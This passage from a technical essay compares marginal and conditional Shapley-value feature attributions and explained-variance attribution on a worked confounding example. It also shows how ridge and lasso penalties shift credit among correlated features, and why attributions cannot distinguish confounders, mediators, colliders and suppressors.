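The right-hand side no longer contains the model. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) derives the same result for the probability of a label. Given only X1, the expected outcome is 2.5 whether or not the data set includes a column for Z. Adding Z therefore creates new coalitions but doesn't change the values of the old ones. The equality is exact only for a correctly fitted model, and a poor fit or a penalty on large coefficients breaks it.

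In the marginal columns, by contrast, adding Z to the model changes the coefficients, so the value of knowing X1 alone falls from 2 to 1 and that of knowing X2 alone falls from 2 to 0.

The Shapley formula turns the eight values into these credits:

| | Marginal, without Z | Marginal, with Z | Conditional, without Z | Conditional, with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.58 |
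| Z | – | 3 | – | 1.58 |

X2 adds nothing to the conditional value once Z is known, so all of its credit comes from the three of the six orders in which it precedes Z and acts as a proxy for it. X2 adds 4 in each of the two orders where it comes first and 1.5 in the order X1, X2, Z. Its conditional Shapley value is therefore 9.5 / 6, or about 1.58.

X2 and Z get equal credit here because of this person's particular values. The expected outcome is 4 given either variable alone, and also 4 given either one together with X1. The two are therefore interchangeable as players, and the symmetry axiom requires equal credit. For someone with the same x1 and x2 but z = 2, X2 again gets 1.58, while Z gets 5.08 and X1 gets 0.33.

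Averaged over the population, the absolute conditional credits are 2.31 for X1 and 1.57 for X2 when the model excludes Z. When it includes Z, they are 1.56 for X1, 0.90 for X2 and 1.93 for Z. Z ranks first, as it does in the marginal ranking. But even when an analyst measures the confounder perfectly and fits the right model, X2 still receives a sizeable conditional credit despite having no effect on the outcome.

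### Dividing explained variance

Statisticians divided credit among correlated predictors long before SHAP, but for the accuracy of a whole regression rather than for a single prediction. The method scores each set of features by the share of the outcome's variance (R²) that a regression on those features alone explains, so the analyst refits the model for every subset. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley performance attribution for least-squares regression*, note that researchers have rediscovered this method many times, often without reference to Shapley. They list several versions going back to 1980, including Lipovetsky and Conklin's from 2001.

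In the running example, we leave the payoff in units of variance for simplicity. X1 alone explains 12.5, X2 alone explains 8, and the two together explain 14. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders gives X1 a credit of 9.25 and X2 a credit of 4.75. Z alone explains 16, and adding X2 does not change this. Z and X1 together explain 17, as do all three features.

| | Without Z | With Z |
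|---|---|---|
| X1 | 9.25 | 5.67 |
| X2 | 4.75 | 2.92 |
| Z | – | 8.42 |
| Total explained | 14 | 17 |

The pattern resembles the conditional credits. X2 keeps about three fifths of its credit even though it explains nothing beyond what Z explains.

In a correctly fitted model, a feature's Shapley share of the explained variance equals the covariance between its conditional credit and the outcome. This is because the covariance between the outcome and E[Y | X_S] equals the variance that the features in S explain, and Shapley values are linear in the value function. In the model without Z, for instance, the conditional credit of X1 is 2.25x1 − 0.5x2, and the covariances of X1 and X2 with Y are 5 and 4, so X1's share is 2.25 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 9.25. Bell and colleagues call explaining a single prediction "a very different task" and see little relation between the two methods, which is fair for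 marginal credits but not for conditional credits of a correctly fitted model.

Frye and colleagues found a similar agreement in data on drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the accuracy among the features. Each feature's share matched its conditional credit in the original forest, averaged over the data, and differed from its marginal credit.

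Bell and colleagues measure R² on fresh data, where a feature's credit can be negative. Their small simulated example has three correlated features with true weights of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1. The full regression has an R² of 0.92, and the credits are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The third feature's credit is negative despite its positive weight because a regression on that feature alone predicts the test data worse than always guessing zero, and the Shapley average over feature orders includes that result.

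Credit of this kind is a poor guide to which features to keep. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature with no credit is always redundant given the others, but a redundant feature can still have positive credit. Its example is a chain in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and only X3 directly affects the outcome. If X1 and each step's noise have variance 1, X1, X2 and X3 receive 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83 of the 3 units of explained variance, although X3 alone explains all 3.

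### The argument for breaking correlations

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version is the right definition and that Lundberg and Lee's software was therefore better than the theory behind it. The paper's simplest example has two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and a model that returns x1 and ignores x2.

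Suppose both features are 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the two Shapley values must sum to 1/2. In the conditional version, knowing one feature determines the other. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the expected prediction to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4. In the marginal version, setting x2 to 1 leaves the average of x1 at 1/2. Since x2 is irrelevant to the model, it gets 0 and x1 gets the full 1/2.

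This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing. The axiom applies to the value function, and under the conditional version x2 changes the value of a coalition. Janzing and colleagues accept this point but reply that people who ask for an explanation care about whether the model itself uses the feature.

Their deeper argument is causal and rests on the distinction between a person's true features and the numbers fed into the model. True features may affect one another in complicated ways, but the model's inputs jointly determine the output without affecting one another. Overwriting one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the expected output is exactly the marginal value. The overwritten input is no longer correlated with the others, but the others remain correlated with one another. This reasoning requires no causal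 graph of the world because it concerns only the model's output.

Rozenfeld adds that the conditional version implicitly treats correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional credits are the average of the credits under two causal assumptions. In the running example without Z, the credits for X1 and X2 would be 2.5 and 1.5 if X1 determined X2, since X1 would get credit for everything it reveals, and 0 and 4 if X2 determined X1. Averaging these gives the conditional credits, 1.25 and 2.75. Neither assumption is true in the example, because Z drives both features.

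This objection is strong against anyone who reads conditional credits as effects, but weaker against Frye and colleagues, who take them to describe how the model depends on the information in each feature, whatever formula it uses. Learning that x2 = 2 does raise the expected prediction to 4, and saying so requires no causal assumption.

### The objection from impossible cases

The marginal version breaks correlations by combining features from different people. Some combinations could never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driver's licence. Frye and colleagues show a similar effect by keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and taking the rest from other images, which produces a jumble unlike anything in the training data. A model's behavior on such inputs depends largely on arbitrary details of how it was built, and the marginal version averages that behavior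 into the explanation. Researchers call these inputs "off-manifold" because they lie outside the manifold, the region that contains the real data.

Frye and colleagues showed how much this can matter by simulating cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the first five features instead followed the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found these cases with 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should give the five largest credits to the five deviant features. The marginal version failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. It combined features from different cases, which created new outliers by mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1. The conditional version failed far less often.

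Most of the experiments in the dispute take the correct answer from one of the two definitions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* reports that, in a linear model with three normal features, Kernel SHAP performed worse than all the proposed alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for the best alternative. But Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues found the marginal version more accurate in their own simulations with linear models, but they measured error as the distance from coefficient × (value − mean), which is the marginal credit. Because each test presupposes the definition it favors, the results show that the versions differ considerably, but not which one is better.

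Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ greatly in practice. Aas and colleagues explained the predictions of a mortgage-default model with 28 features, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to their conditional method and lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so part of this difference could be estimation error.

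A linear model extrapolates predictably, so the impossible cases do it little harm. The trouble comes instead from coefficients that the data cannot determine. If X2 were an exact copy of X1, the models 3X1 and 3X2 would make identical predictions for every real person, but marginal Shapley values would give all the credit to X1 in the first and to X2 in the second. Conditional Shapley values would split the credit equally in both. More generally, Frye and colleagues prove that two models that agree on all real cases always have the same conditional explanation, even if their marginal explanations differ.

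The same property affects audits for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal credit for sex was zero, but its conditional credits resembled those of the original. An auditor who saw only the marginal explanation would conclude that sex no longer mattered, even though the predictions had barely changed.

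Conditional Shapley values can miss differences in how models behave outside the data. If two features that had always moved together stopped doing so, perhaps because a sensor failed, the models 3X1 and 3X2 would start to give different predictions, even though their conditional explanations had been identical.

### Problems with both versions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". It objects that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Its example is a model whose third feature is the product of the first two, a common way to capture interactions. To value the first two features alone, the marginal version replaces the third with numbers that are not their product, so nearly every evaluation uses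 an input that cannot exist.

Their main objection to the conditional version is that somebody has to decide which features count as players. They consider a model with features A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. The predictions stay the same, but the credits of A and B both change. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking variable that matched it perfectly, two audits of effectively the same model could produce different estimates of B's influence.

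In the running example, listing X2 twice in the model without Z changes our person's conditional credits to 0.83 for X1 and 1.58 for each copy of X2. Adding Z instead of the second copy gives exactly the same credits. For this person, then, we can't tell from the conditional credits whether the confounder was measured or a column was duplicated. With nine copies of X2, the credit of X1 would be only 0.25, because X1 would add something only when it came before all nine.

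Conditional Shapley values are also harder to compute. With d features there are 2^d subsets, and each may need its own conditional distribution. Kumar and colleagues point out that estimating these distributions means modeling relationships that the original model may never have learned. The explanation then depends on a second model, which can have its own errors.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes ManifoldShap, a compromise between the marginal and conditional versions. It fills in the unknown features as the marginal version does, but averages only over combinations within a region of realistic cases. Changes to the model outside that region therefore do not affect the explanation.

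The compromise doesn't settle the original disagreement. In the example with two features that are always equal, only combinations where they match are realistic. If x2 is set to 1 and unrealistic combinations are excluded, x1 must also be 1, so the ignored feature gets a credit of 1/4, as it does under the conditional version. When features are less strongly correlated, the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the realistic region.

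### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are right in general. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should use marginal values, and someone who wants to learn about relationships in the data may prefer conditional ones.

Chen and colleagues' mortality model uses four features and leaves out body mass index (BMI), so BMI gets no marginal credit. When they computed conditional values with BMI as a fifth player, it received credit because it is correlated with the four features, and the credit given to those features fell. They suggest that this could help reveal whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive variable that its builders had removed, though they add that a simple check of correlations could also do so.

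The same approach applies to the running example if we explain the model 2X1 + X2 with Z as a third player. A person with z = 1 has an expected value of 1 on both features, so knowing Z alone gives an expected prediction of 3. The conditional credits are 0.83 for X1, 2.08 for X2 and 1.08 for Z. This is a third conditional explanation of the same prediction of 4. In the explanation of the model that contains Z, Z gets 1.58 instead. The method can reveal a confounder that the model omits, but only if somebody has recorded it.

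Chen and colleagues used data from LendingClub, a site where individuals lend money to one another. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features twice, once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell after each change. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking.

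The result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal credit on that scale equals the drop in the log odds when the feature is set to its average. Chen and colleagues explain that, for a linear model, ranking features by marginal credit puts the most effective changes first. Conditional Shapley values give some of the credit to features that the model barely uses, and changing those features has little effect on the prediction.

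The experiment also measured only predicted default, not whether applicants who changed these features would be more likely to repay their loans. In the model 2X1 + X2, lowering X2 from 2 to its average of 0 reduces the prediction by 2 and leaves the outcome unchanged. The marginal explanation could help an applicant get a loan from a lender that uses this model, but the applicant's true risk would be the same as before.

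Chen and colleagues recommend the conditional version for discovering which variables matter in the world, based on a gene-expression experiment with one kind of penalized regression. The running example gives some reason for caution. When the model contains Z, the marginal credits of 1, 0 and 3 match the direct effects of the three variables, while the conditional version gives 1.58 to a variable with no effect. When Z is missing, both versions credit X2, and the conditional version gives it more.

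In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey treat marginal and conditional Shapley values as answers to different questions. Marginal values measure how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to its reference value, while conditional values measure how the expected prediction changes when we observe the feature. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which value function they used, because "the Shapley value" of a correlated feature is otherwise ambiguous.

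### What "interventional" means here

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The name "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the world. Janzing and colleagues say this explicitly, but their formula uses Pearl's do-notation, which elsewhere describes actions in the world.

Taufiq and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "interventional". Janzing and colleagues consider only the causal link from inputs to output. Others apply do-notation to the real features and account for how these affect one another, which leads to causal Shapley values and requires a causal graph. Even specialists mix up the labels. Sarpong and Commey, for example, call the method of Frye and colleagues interventional, although its value function is the conditional expectation.

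A marginal Shapley value can understate or overstate a feature's causal effect on the outcome. In the model X1 + 3Z, overwriting the input Z with 1 gives an expected prediction of 3, which is one less than Z's total effect on the outcome. In the model 2X1 + X2, overwriting X1 with 1 gives an expected prediction of 2, which is one more than X1's effect.

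## How penalties in model fitting move credit between correlated variables

Both analysts in the running example used ordinary least squares and had plenty of data. With less data, or with many correlated features, analysts usually add a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty often improves predictions for new cases, but it also changes how the model divides weight among correlated features, and therefore their marginal credit.

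### Near-duplicate features in small samples

Suppose the second analyst has another record of parental income, V, which equals Z plus noise with variance 0.01. The best model is still X1 + 3Z, with a coefficient of zero on V. But if the sample has only 100 people and the noise in Y has variance 1, the fitted coefficient on V is typically off by about 1 in either direction. This is because the variance of a least-squares coefficient is roughly the noise variance divided by the product of the sample size and the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For V, that is 1/(100 × 0.01) = 1.

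The sum of the coefficients of Z and V has a much smaller standard error, about 0.17. One sample might therefore give Z and V coefficients of 2 and 1, and another might give 4 and −1. The two models make nearly the same prediction for everyone, but for a person with z = v = 1, the marginal credits of Z and V are 2 and 1 in the first model and 4 and −1 in the second. V gets a negative coefficient in half of all samples and a larger coefficient than Z in about 7%. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that, in practice, SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one.

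More data improves precision, but slowly. If the noise in V were ten times smaller, the analyst would need a hundred times as many people to get the same precision.

Penalties are the standard remedy. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes the least-squares coefficients in a simulation with 54 features and 100 cases as "wild but unbiased". Penalized coefficients were biased toward zero but were much closer to the true values and predicted better. Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest. This selects for accurate predictions, regardless of which variables they come from.

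### Ridge spreads weight

Ridge regression minimizes the expected squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. In the least-squares equations, this adds λ to the variance of every feature and leaves the covariances alone. With λ = 1 and Z in the model, the running example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1\\1&3&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\beta_1\\\beta_2\\\beta_Z\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\4\\4\end{pmatrix},$$

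where the right-hand side holds the covariances of X1, X2 and Z with Y. The solution is about (1.08, 0.58, 1.17), compared with (1, 0, 3) under least squares. For the person in the example, the marginal credits are 1.08 for X1, 1.17 for X2 and 1.17 for Z. X2 gets as much credit as the confounder, although the analyst has measured the confounder perfectly.

Squaring the coefficients penalizes one large coefficient more than several smaller ones with the same sum. One coefficient of 3 adds 9 to the penalty, while three coefficients of 1 add only 3 in total. Because X1 and X2 both carry information about Z, moving some of Z's weight to them can reduce the penalty, though it makes the errors somewhat larger.

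The coefficient of X1 is close to its true effect of 1 only because the errors from shrinkage and confounding happen to nearly cancel. Ridge coefficients are linear in the outcome, so we can fit the two parts of Y separately. The part that comes from X1 gives X1 a coefficient of 0.58 because of shrinkage, and the part that comes from 3Z adds 0.5 because of confounding.

Hastie shows that one can approximate ridge regression by copying each case many times, adding random noise to the features and applying ordinary least squares. In this example the noise would have variance 1. The ridge model therefore adjusts for Z as though it were measured with noise, which leaves some of the confounding in place.

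The omitted-variable formula still holds if ridge coefficients replace all the least-squares ones. A ridge regression of Z on X1 and X2 with the same penalty has coefficients of 1/4. Z's ridge coefficient in the full model is 1.17, so adding Z lowers the coefficients of X1 and X2 by 1.17 × 1/4 = 0.29 each, compared with 1 each under least squares. An analyst who compared the ridge models with and without Z would conclude that Z had confounded the other features only slightly.

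As the penalty grows, correlations among the features matter less, and the ratio of the coefficients approaches 5:4:4, the ratio of the features' covariances with Y. For this person, X2 gets more credit than Z at any penalty above 1, and the most credit of all three features at λ = 10. These penalties are added to the average squared error. If the squared error is instead summed over 1,000 people, the equivalent of λ = 1 is a penalty of 1,000, so a fixed penalty added to the sum loses its influence as the data grow.

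Near-duplicates are more sensitive to the penalty. Even with unlimited data, λ = 0.1 gives V about 48% of the weight it shares with Z. The penalty keeps the credits stable from sample to sample, but only by splitting them almost equally between a cause and its copy. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that exact duplicates always get equal ridge coefficients. *Random lasso* (2011) objects that ridge pulls the coefficients of highly correlated features together even if their true values differ or have opposite signs.

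### Lasso concentrates weight

The lasso penalizes the absolute values of coefficients instead of their squares. One coefficient of 3 gets the same penalty as three coefficients of 1, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce the penalty, and the lasso often sets coefficients to exactly zero.

Minimizing half the expected squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients gives the coefficients (1, 0, 3 − λ) for any λ up to 3. In a lasso solution, every feature with a nonzero coefficient must have a covariance of size λ with the residual, and no other feature may have a larger one. This solution meets both conditions because the residual is λZ plus noise, which has covariance λ with each of X1, X2 and Z.

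With λ = 1 the coefficients are (1, 0, 2). X2's coefficient of zero matches its lack of effect on Y, but the lasso only barely excludes X2. If X2 depended on Z even slightly more strongly, its covariance with the residual would exceed λ and it would enter the model, still without any effect on Y. With λ = 3 the lasso drops Z, the variable with the largest effect, and keeps only X1.

| Fitting method | X1, without Z | X2, without Z | X1, with Z | X2, with Z | Z | Prediction, without and with Z |
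|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 3.13 and 3.42 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.99 and 1.23 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Lasso, λ = 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The first five columns of numbers are marginal credits for the same person. In the last row, adding Z to the lasso's candidate variables changes nothing, so the comparison that revealed the confounder under least squares does not reveal it here.

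These results also depend on the units. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes that analysts usually scale every feature to variance 1 before applying a penalty, so that changing from dollars to thousands of dollars doesn't alter the model. X1 and X2 have twice the variance of Z, so scaling increases the penalty on their coefficients relative to Z's. With scaled features and λ = 3, the lasso drops X1 and keeps Z, with credits of 0, 0 and 1. Ridge with λ = 1 still gives X2 a credit of 0.92.

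Zou and Hastie observe that when several features are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep one of them, chosen arbitrarily. When two features are exact duplicates, the lasso has no unique solution, because any split of the weight between them gives the same penalty as long as the two coefficients don't have opposite signs.

A lasso can also credit a summary of the causes instead of the causes themselves. Suppose Y = A + B, and a third feature records A + B with a little noise but has no effect on Y. Predicting Y from the summary takes one coefficient of about 1 instead of two, so the penalty is smaller. The same effect explains why a regularized model credits useless advertising in the simulated subscriber data from *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues.

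### Confounding that the penalty creates

An analyst who cares about the effect of X1 might leave its coefficient unpenalized and shrink only the control variables, but this makes the misattribution worse. With a ridge penalty of 1 on X2 and Z alone, the coefficients of X1, X2 and Z are 1.86, 0.43 and 0.86. X1's coefficient is almost back to 2, its value when Z was missing, because the fit can shift weight from Z to X1 without adding to the penalty.

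Shrinking the coefficients of control variables can bias the estimated effect of a treatment, which Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) call "regularization-induced confounding" in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, in which the treatment and a confounder each had an effect of 0.1 and had a correlation of 0.7. Nearly all the other control variables were irrelevant. Shrinking the controls' coefficients biased the estimated treatment effect by 0.048 on average, nearly half its true size, compared with 0.001 for least squares. The resulting intervals were less than half as wide as those from least squares, but they contained the true effect in only 35% of the data sets, compared with 96% for least squares.

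The risk of bias is greatest for a confounder that strongly predicts the treatment but only weakly predicts the outcome. Such a variable adds little to the model's accuracy, so a penalty can remove most of its weight. According to *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025), the resulting bias arises even when the model is otherwise correct.

### Spreading credit with the model or with the explanation

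Someone searching for causes may still prefer spread-out credit, since a cause that the lasso drops gets no marginal credit. Chen and colleagues tested this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They then fitted a lasso, ranked the genes by average absolute credit and counted how many of the 40 ranked at or above each position.

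The conditional ranking found more causal genes than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order. Chen and colleagues then kept the marginal values but replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The elastic net also found more causal genes than the lasso, and they judged it about as effective as switching to conditional values. They did not try the elastic net with conditional values. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

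Both remedies also return some credit to Z in the running example, but they give X2 exactly as much as Z. With λ = 3 the lasso model is just X1, so the marginal credits are 1, 0 and 0. The conditional credits are 1/3 each, because the expected value of X1 is 1 for this person whichever of the three variables we know. Adding half the sum of squared coefficients to the lasso objective instead gives an elastic net with coefficients of 0.58, 0.08 and 0.17, and the marginal credits become 0.58, 0.17 and 0.17.

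The conditional explanation does better across the whole population. The average absolute credits are 0.87 for X1, 0.34 for Z and 0.19 for X2, so the dropped cause ranks above its proxy. This kind of improvement counted in the gene experiment, which measured how early the causal genes appeared in the list, not how much credit the other 960 received. All 40 causes were also in the data, so there was no hidden confounder. Spreading credit is therefore a reasonable way to choose genes for further testing, though it gives poor estimates of what each gene does.

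### Rankings that change on retraining

Modern predictive models often concentrate or spread credit without an explicit penalty. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that when several features are correlated, the one the first trees happen to use has an advantage in later trees. Random forests build their trees independently and consider only some of the features at each split, so features are used in place of one another, which Hastie likens to ridge regression.

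Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted models on the same breast cancer data, changing only the random seeds. The data had 30 features, and 21 pairs of them had correlations above 0.9. The average rank correlation between the models' SHAP rankings was 0.376. Averaging the credits over a varied set of independently trained models raised it to 0.925. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, the gain was much smaller, from 0.958 to 0.977. Averaging tends to equalize credit among correlated features, and the simulations counted equal shares as correct, so the results are evidence of repeatability but provide little evidence about causes.

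A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that if retraining can reverse the order of two features, no ranking can at once agree with every retrained model, stay the same for all of them and avoid ties. The same authors found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They also treat the lasso as always keeping exactly one feature from a correlated group, which is too strong because with λ = 1 it keeps both X1 and Z, whose correlation is 0.71.

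In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran a large comparison of methods that included ridge, lasso and Shapley values. They found that explanations were less stable than predictions and that a model's accuracy was unrelated to the stability of its explanation.

The penalty can also change a ranking systematically. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 ridge-penalized logistic regressions to distinguish tumors from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 divisions of the data. Strongly and weakly penalized models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked genes differently. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions under strong penalties and in 87 under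 weak ones.

Explanations averaged over a range of penalties still depend on which range is chosen. Bensmail simulated researchers who average this way and report the top 50 genes. The list mostly matched one of the fitted models, and the center of the range largely determined which one. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports that used a conventional range.

Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, suggest reporting a range of credit for each feature in a single fitted model. They divide the variance of the model's predictions among the features, and a division is stable if no group of features gets less credit than the variance it would produce by varying alone. In the model 2X1 + X2, X1 alone produces a variance of 8, X2 alone produces 2, and their correlation adds 4. Any division of those 4 units between X1 and X2 is stable, so X1 can receive between 8 and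 12 and X2 between 2 and 6. If the analyst adds Z and refits the model by least squares, X2's share falls to zero, which is outside this range.

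## Confounder, mediator or common effect: what attributions cannot distinguish

When Z is recorded and the model is fitted to plenty of data without a penalty, the fitted model X1 + 3Z has the same coefficients as the equation that generated Y, so its marginal credits match the direct effects. But an analyst has only the data and the model, and other sets of equations could have produced the same data. In some of them Z is a consequence of X1, or even of the outcome, so the causal effects are different even though every credit is the same.

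### Three questions about one feature

A feature can matter in three ways. The prediction may depend on it, the outcome may be associated with it, and changing it may change the outcome. In the running example, X2 matters in only the first two ways. The model's prediction, 2X1 + X2, depends on it, and people with a higher X2 tend to have a higher outcome, but raising X2 does not change the outcome.

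Marginal Shapley values address the first question. Conditional Shapley values of a correctly fitted model address the second, because their value function is the expected outcome given the known features. But they are harder to interpret than a plain association, because they average a feature's contribution over different sets of other known features. Neither addresses the third question.

When an explanation method marks a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, readers will typically assume that the region is correlated with the disease, or even causes it, although the method may have established only that the model uses the region. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the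 outcome. A feature can meet this requirement without having any effect on the outcome, as X2 does.

### Other causal graphs for the same data

Keep the equations for X2 and Y, but let X1 now come first, as a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2, and let

$$Z = \tfrac12 X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \tfrac12.$$

Z still has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and its covariance with X1 is still 2/2 = 1. Since all four variables are normal with mean 0 and the other two equations haven't changed, the joint distribution is the same as before. The fitted models depend only on this distribution, and the marginal and conditional credits depend only on the distribution and the fitted model, so none of them changes.

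Z is now a mediator between X1 and the outcome. For example, Z could be the rank of the person's job and X2 the size of their office. Z can no longer be parental income, because a person's schooling doesn't change it. Raising X1 by one unit raises Y by 1 directly and by 3 × 1/2 through Z, so the total effect of X1 is 2.5 instead of 1.

Z can even be a common effect (collider) of X1 and Y. If the noise in the original equation for Y has variance 1, the following equations give the same joint distribution again:

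$$Y = 2.5\,X_1 + \text{noise of variance } 5.5, \qquad Z = \tfrac{1}{11}(3Y - 2X_1) + \text{noise of variance } \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

Here Z might be a person's savings, which rise with earnings. Among people with the same earnings, those with more schooling have lower savings because of student debt. Z has no effect on the outcome, but it has the largest coefficient in the model and the largest marginal credit for the person in the example.

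A variable with zero credit can still affect the outcome. Suppose X2 comes first, with variance 2, Z is X2/2 plus noise of variance 1/2, and X1 and Y follow their original equations. X2 might be the parents' schooling, which raises their income, Z. The distribution is again the same, but X2 now has a total effect of 1/2 × 4 = 2 on the outcome, all of it through Z, while its marginal credit in the model with Z is zero.

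| Variable | Coefficient in the model with Z | Total effect if Z affects X1 and X2 | Total effect if X1 affects Z | Total effect if X1 and Y affect Z | Total effect if X2 affects Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

If no variable is missing, eight graphs with arrows between the same pairs of variables can produce this distribution. They form a Markov equivalence class, which means they all imply the same independences. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes show how such classes complicate the causal reading of three-variable mediation models in psychology. If the analyst knows that Y affects none of the features, three of the eight remain: the original, the one in which X1 affects Z and the one in which X2 affects Z. The direct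 effects are 1, 0 and 3 in all three graphs, but the total effects differ.

The model without Z gives X1 a coefficient of 2, which is wrong whether Z is a confounder or a mediator:

| Features in the model | Coefficient of X1 | Error if Z is a confounder | Error if Z is a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| X1, X2 | 2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| X1, X2, Z | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

Each added feature removes some of the bias if Z is a confounder, but if Z is a mediator, the smallest model is the right one for estimating X1's total effect. X2 is a consequence of Z, so holding X2 fixed blocks part of the path from X1 through Z to the outcome. When X1's credit falls from 2 to 1 as Z enters the model, an analyst therefore can't tell from the numbers whether the estimate of X1's total effect has improved or worsened.

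This is an old point in statistics. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) observes that researchers measure mediation, confounding and suppression by how much a coefficient changes when a third variable is added, and that mediation and confounding are statistically identical. Only knowledge of the subject can separate them. A better attribution method would not help if it used only the data and the model, because these are the same in every column of the table of total effects.

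### Suppressors

So far, every feature with credit has at least been associated with the outcome. A suppressor can receive credit without any association, because it helps the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

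$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, although the second channel contains nothing of the signal.

If s = 1 and d = 2, then x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the prediction is 1. When s and d are independent with mean 0, the marginal credits are 3 and −2. If s and d are also normal with variance 1, the conditional credits are 1.25 and −0.25. Knowing x2 alone leaves the expected signal at 0. Knowing x1 alone raises it to 1.5, and adding x2 then lowers it to 1. The suppressor's conditional credit is half of that last change. Dividing the explained variance among the features also gives the suppressor a share, in this case a quarter.

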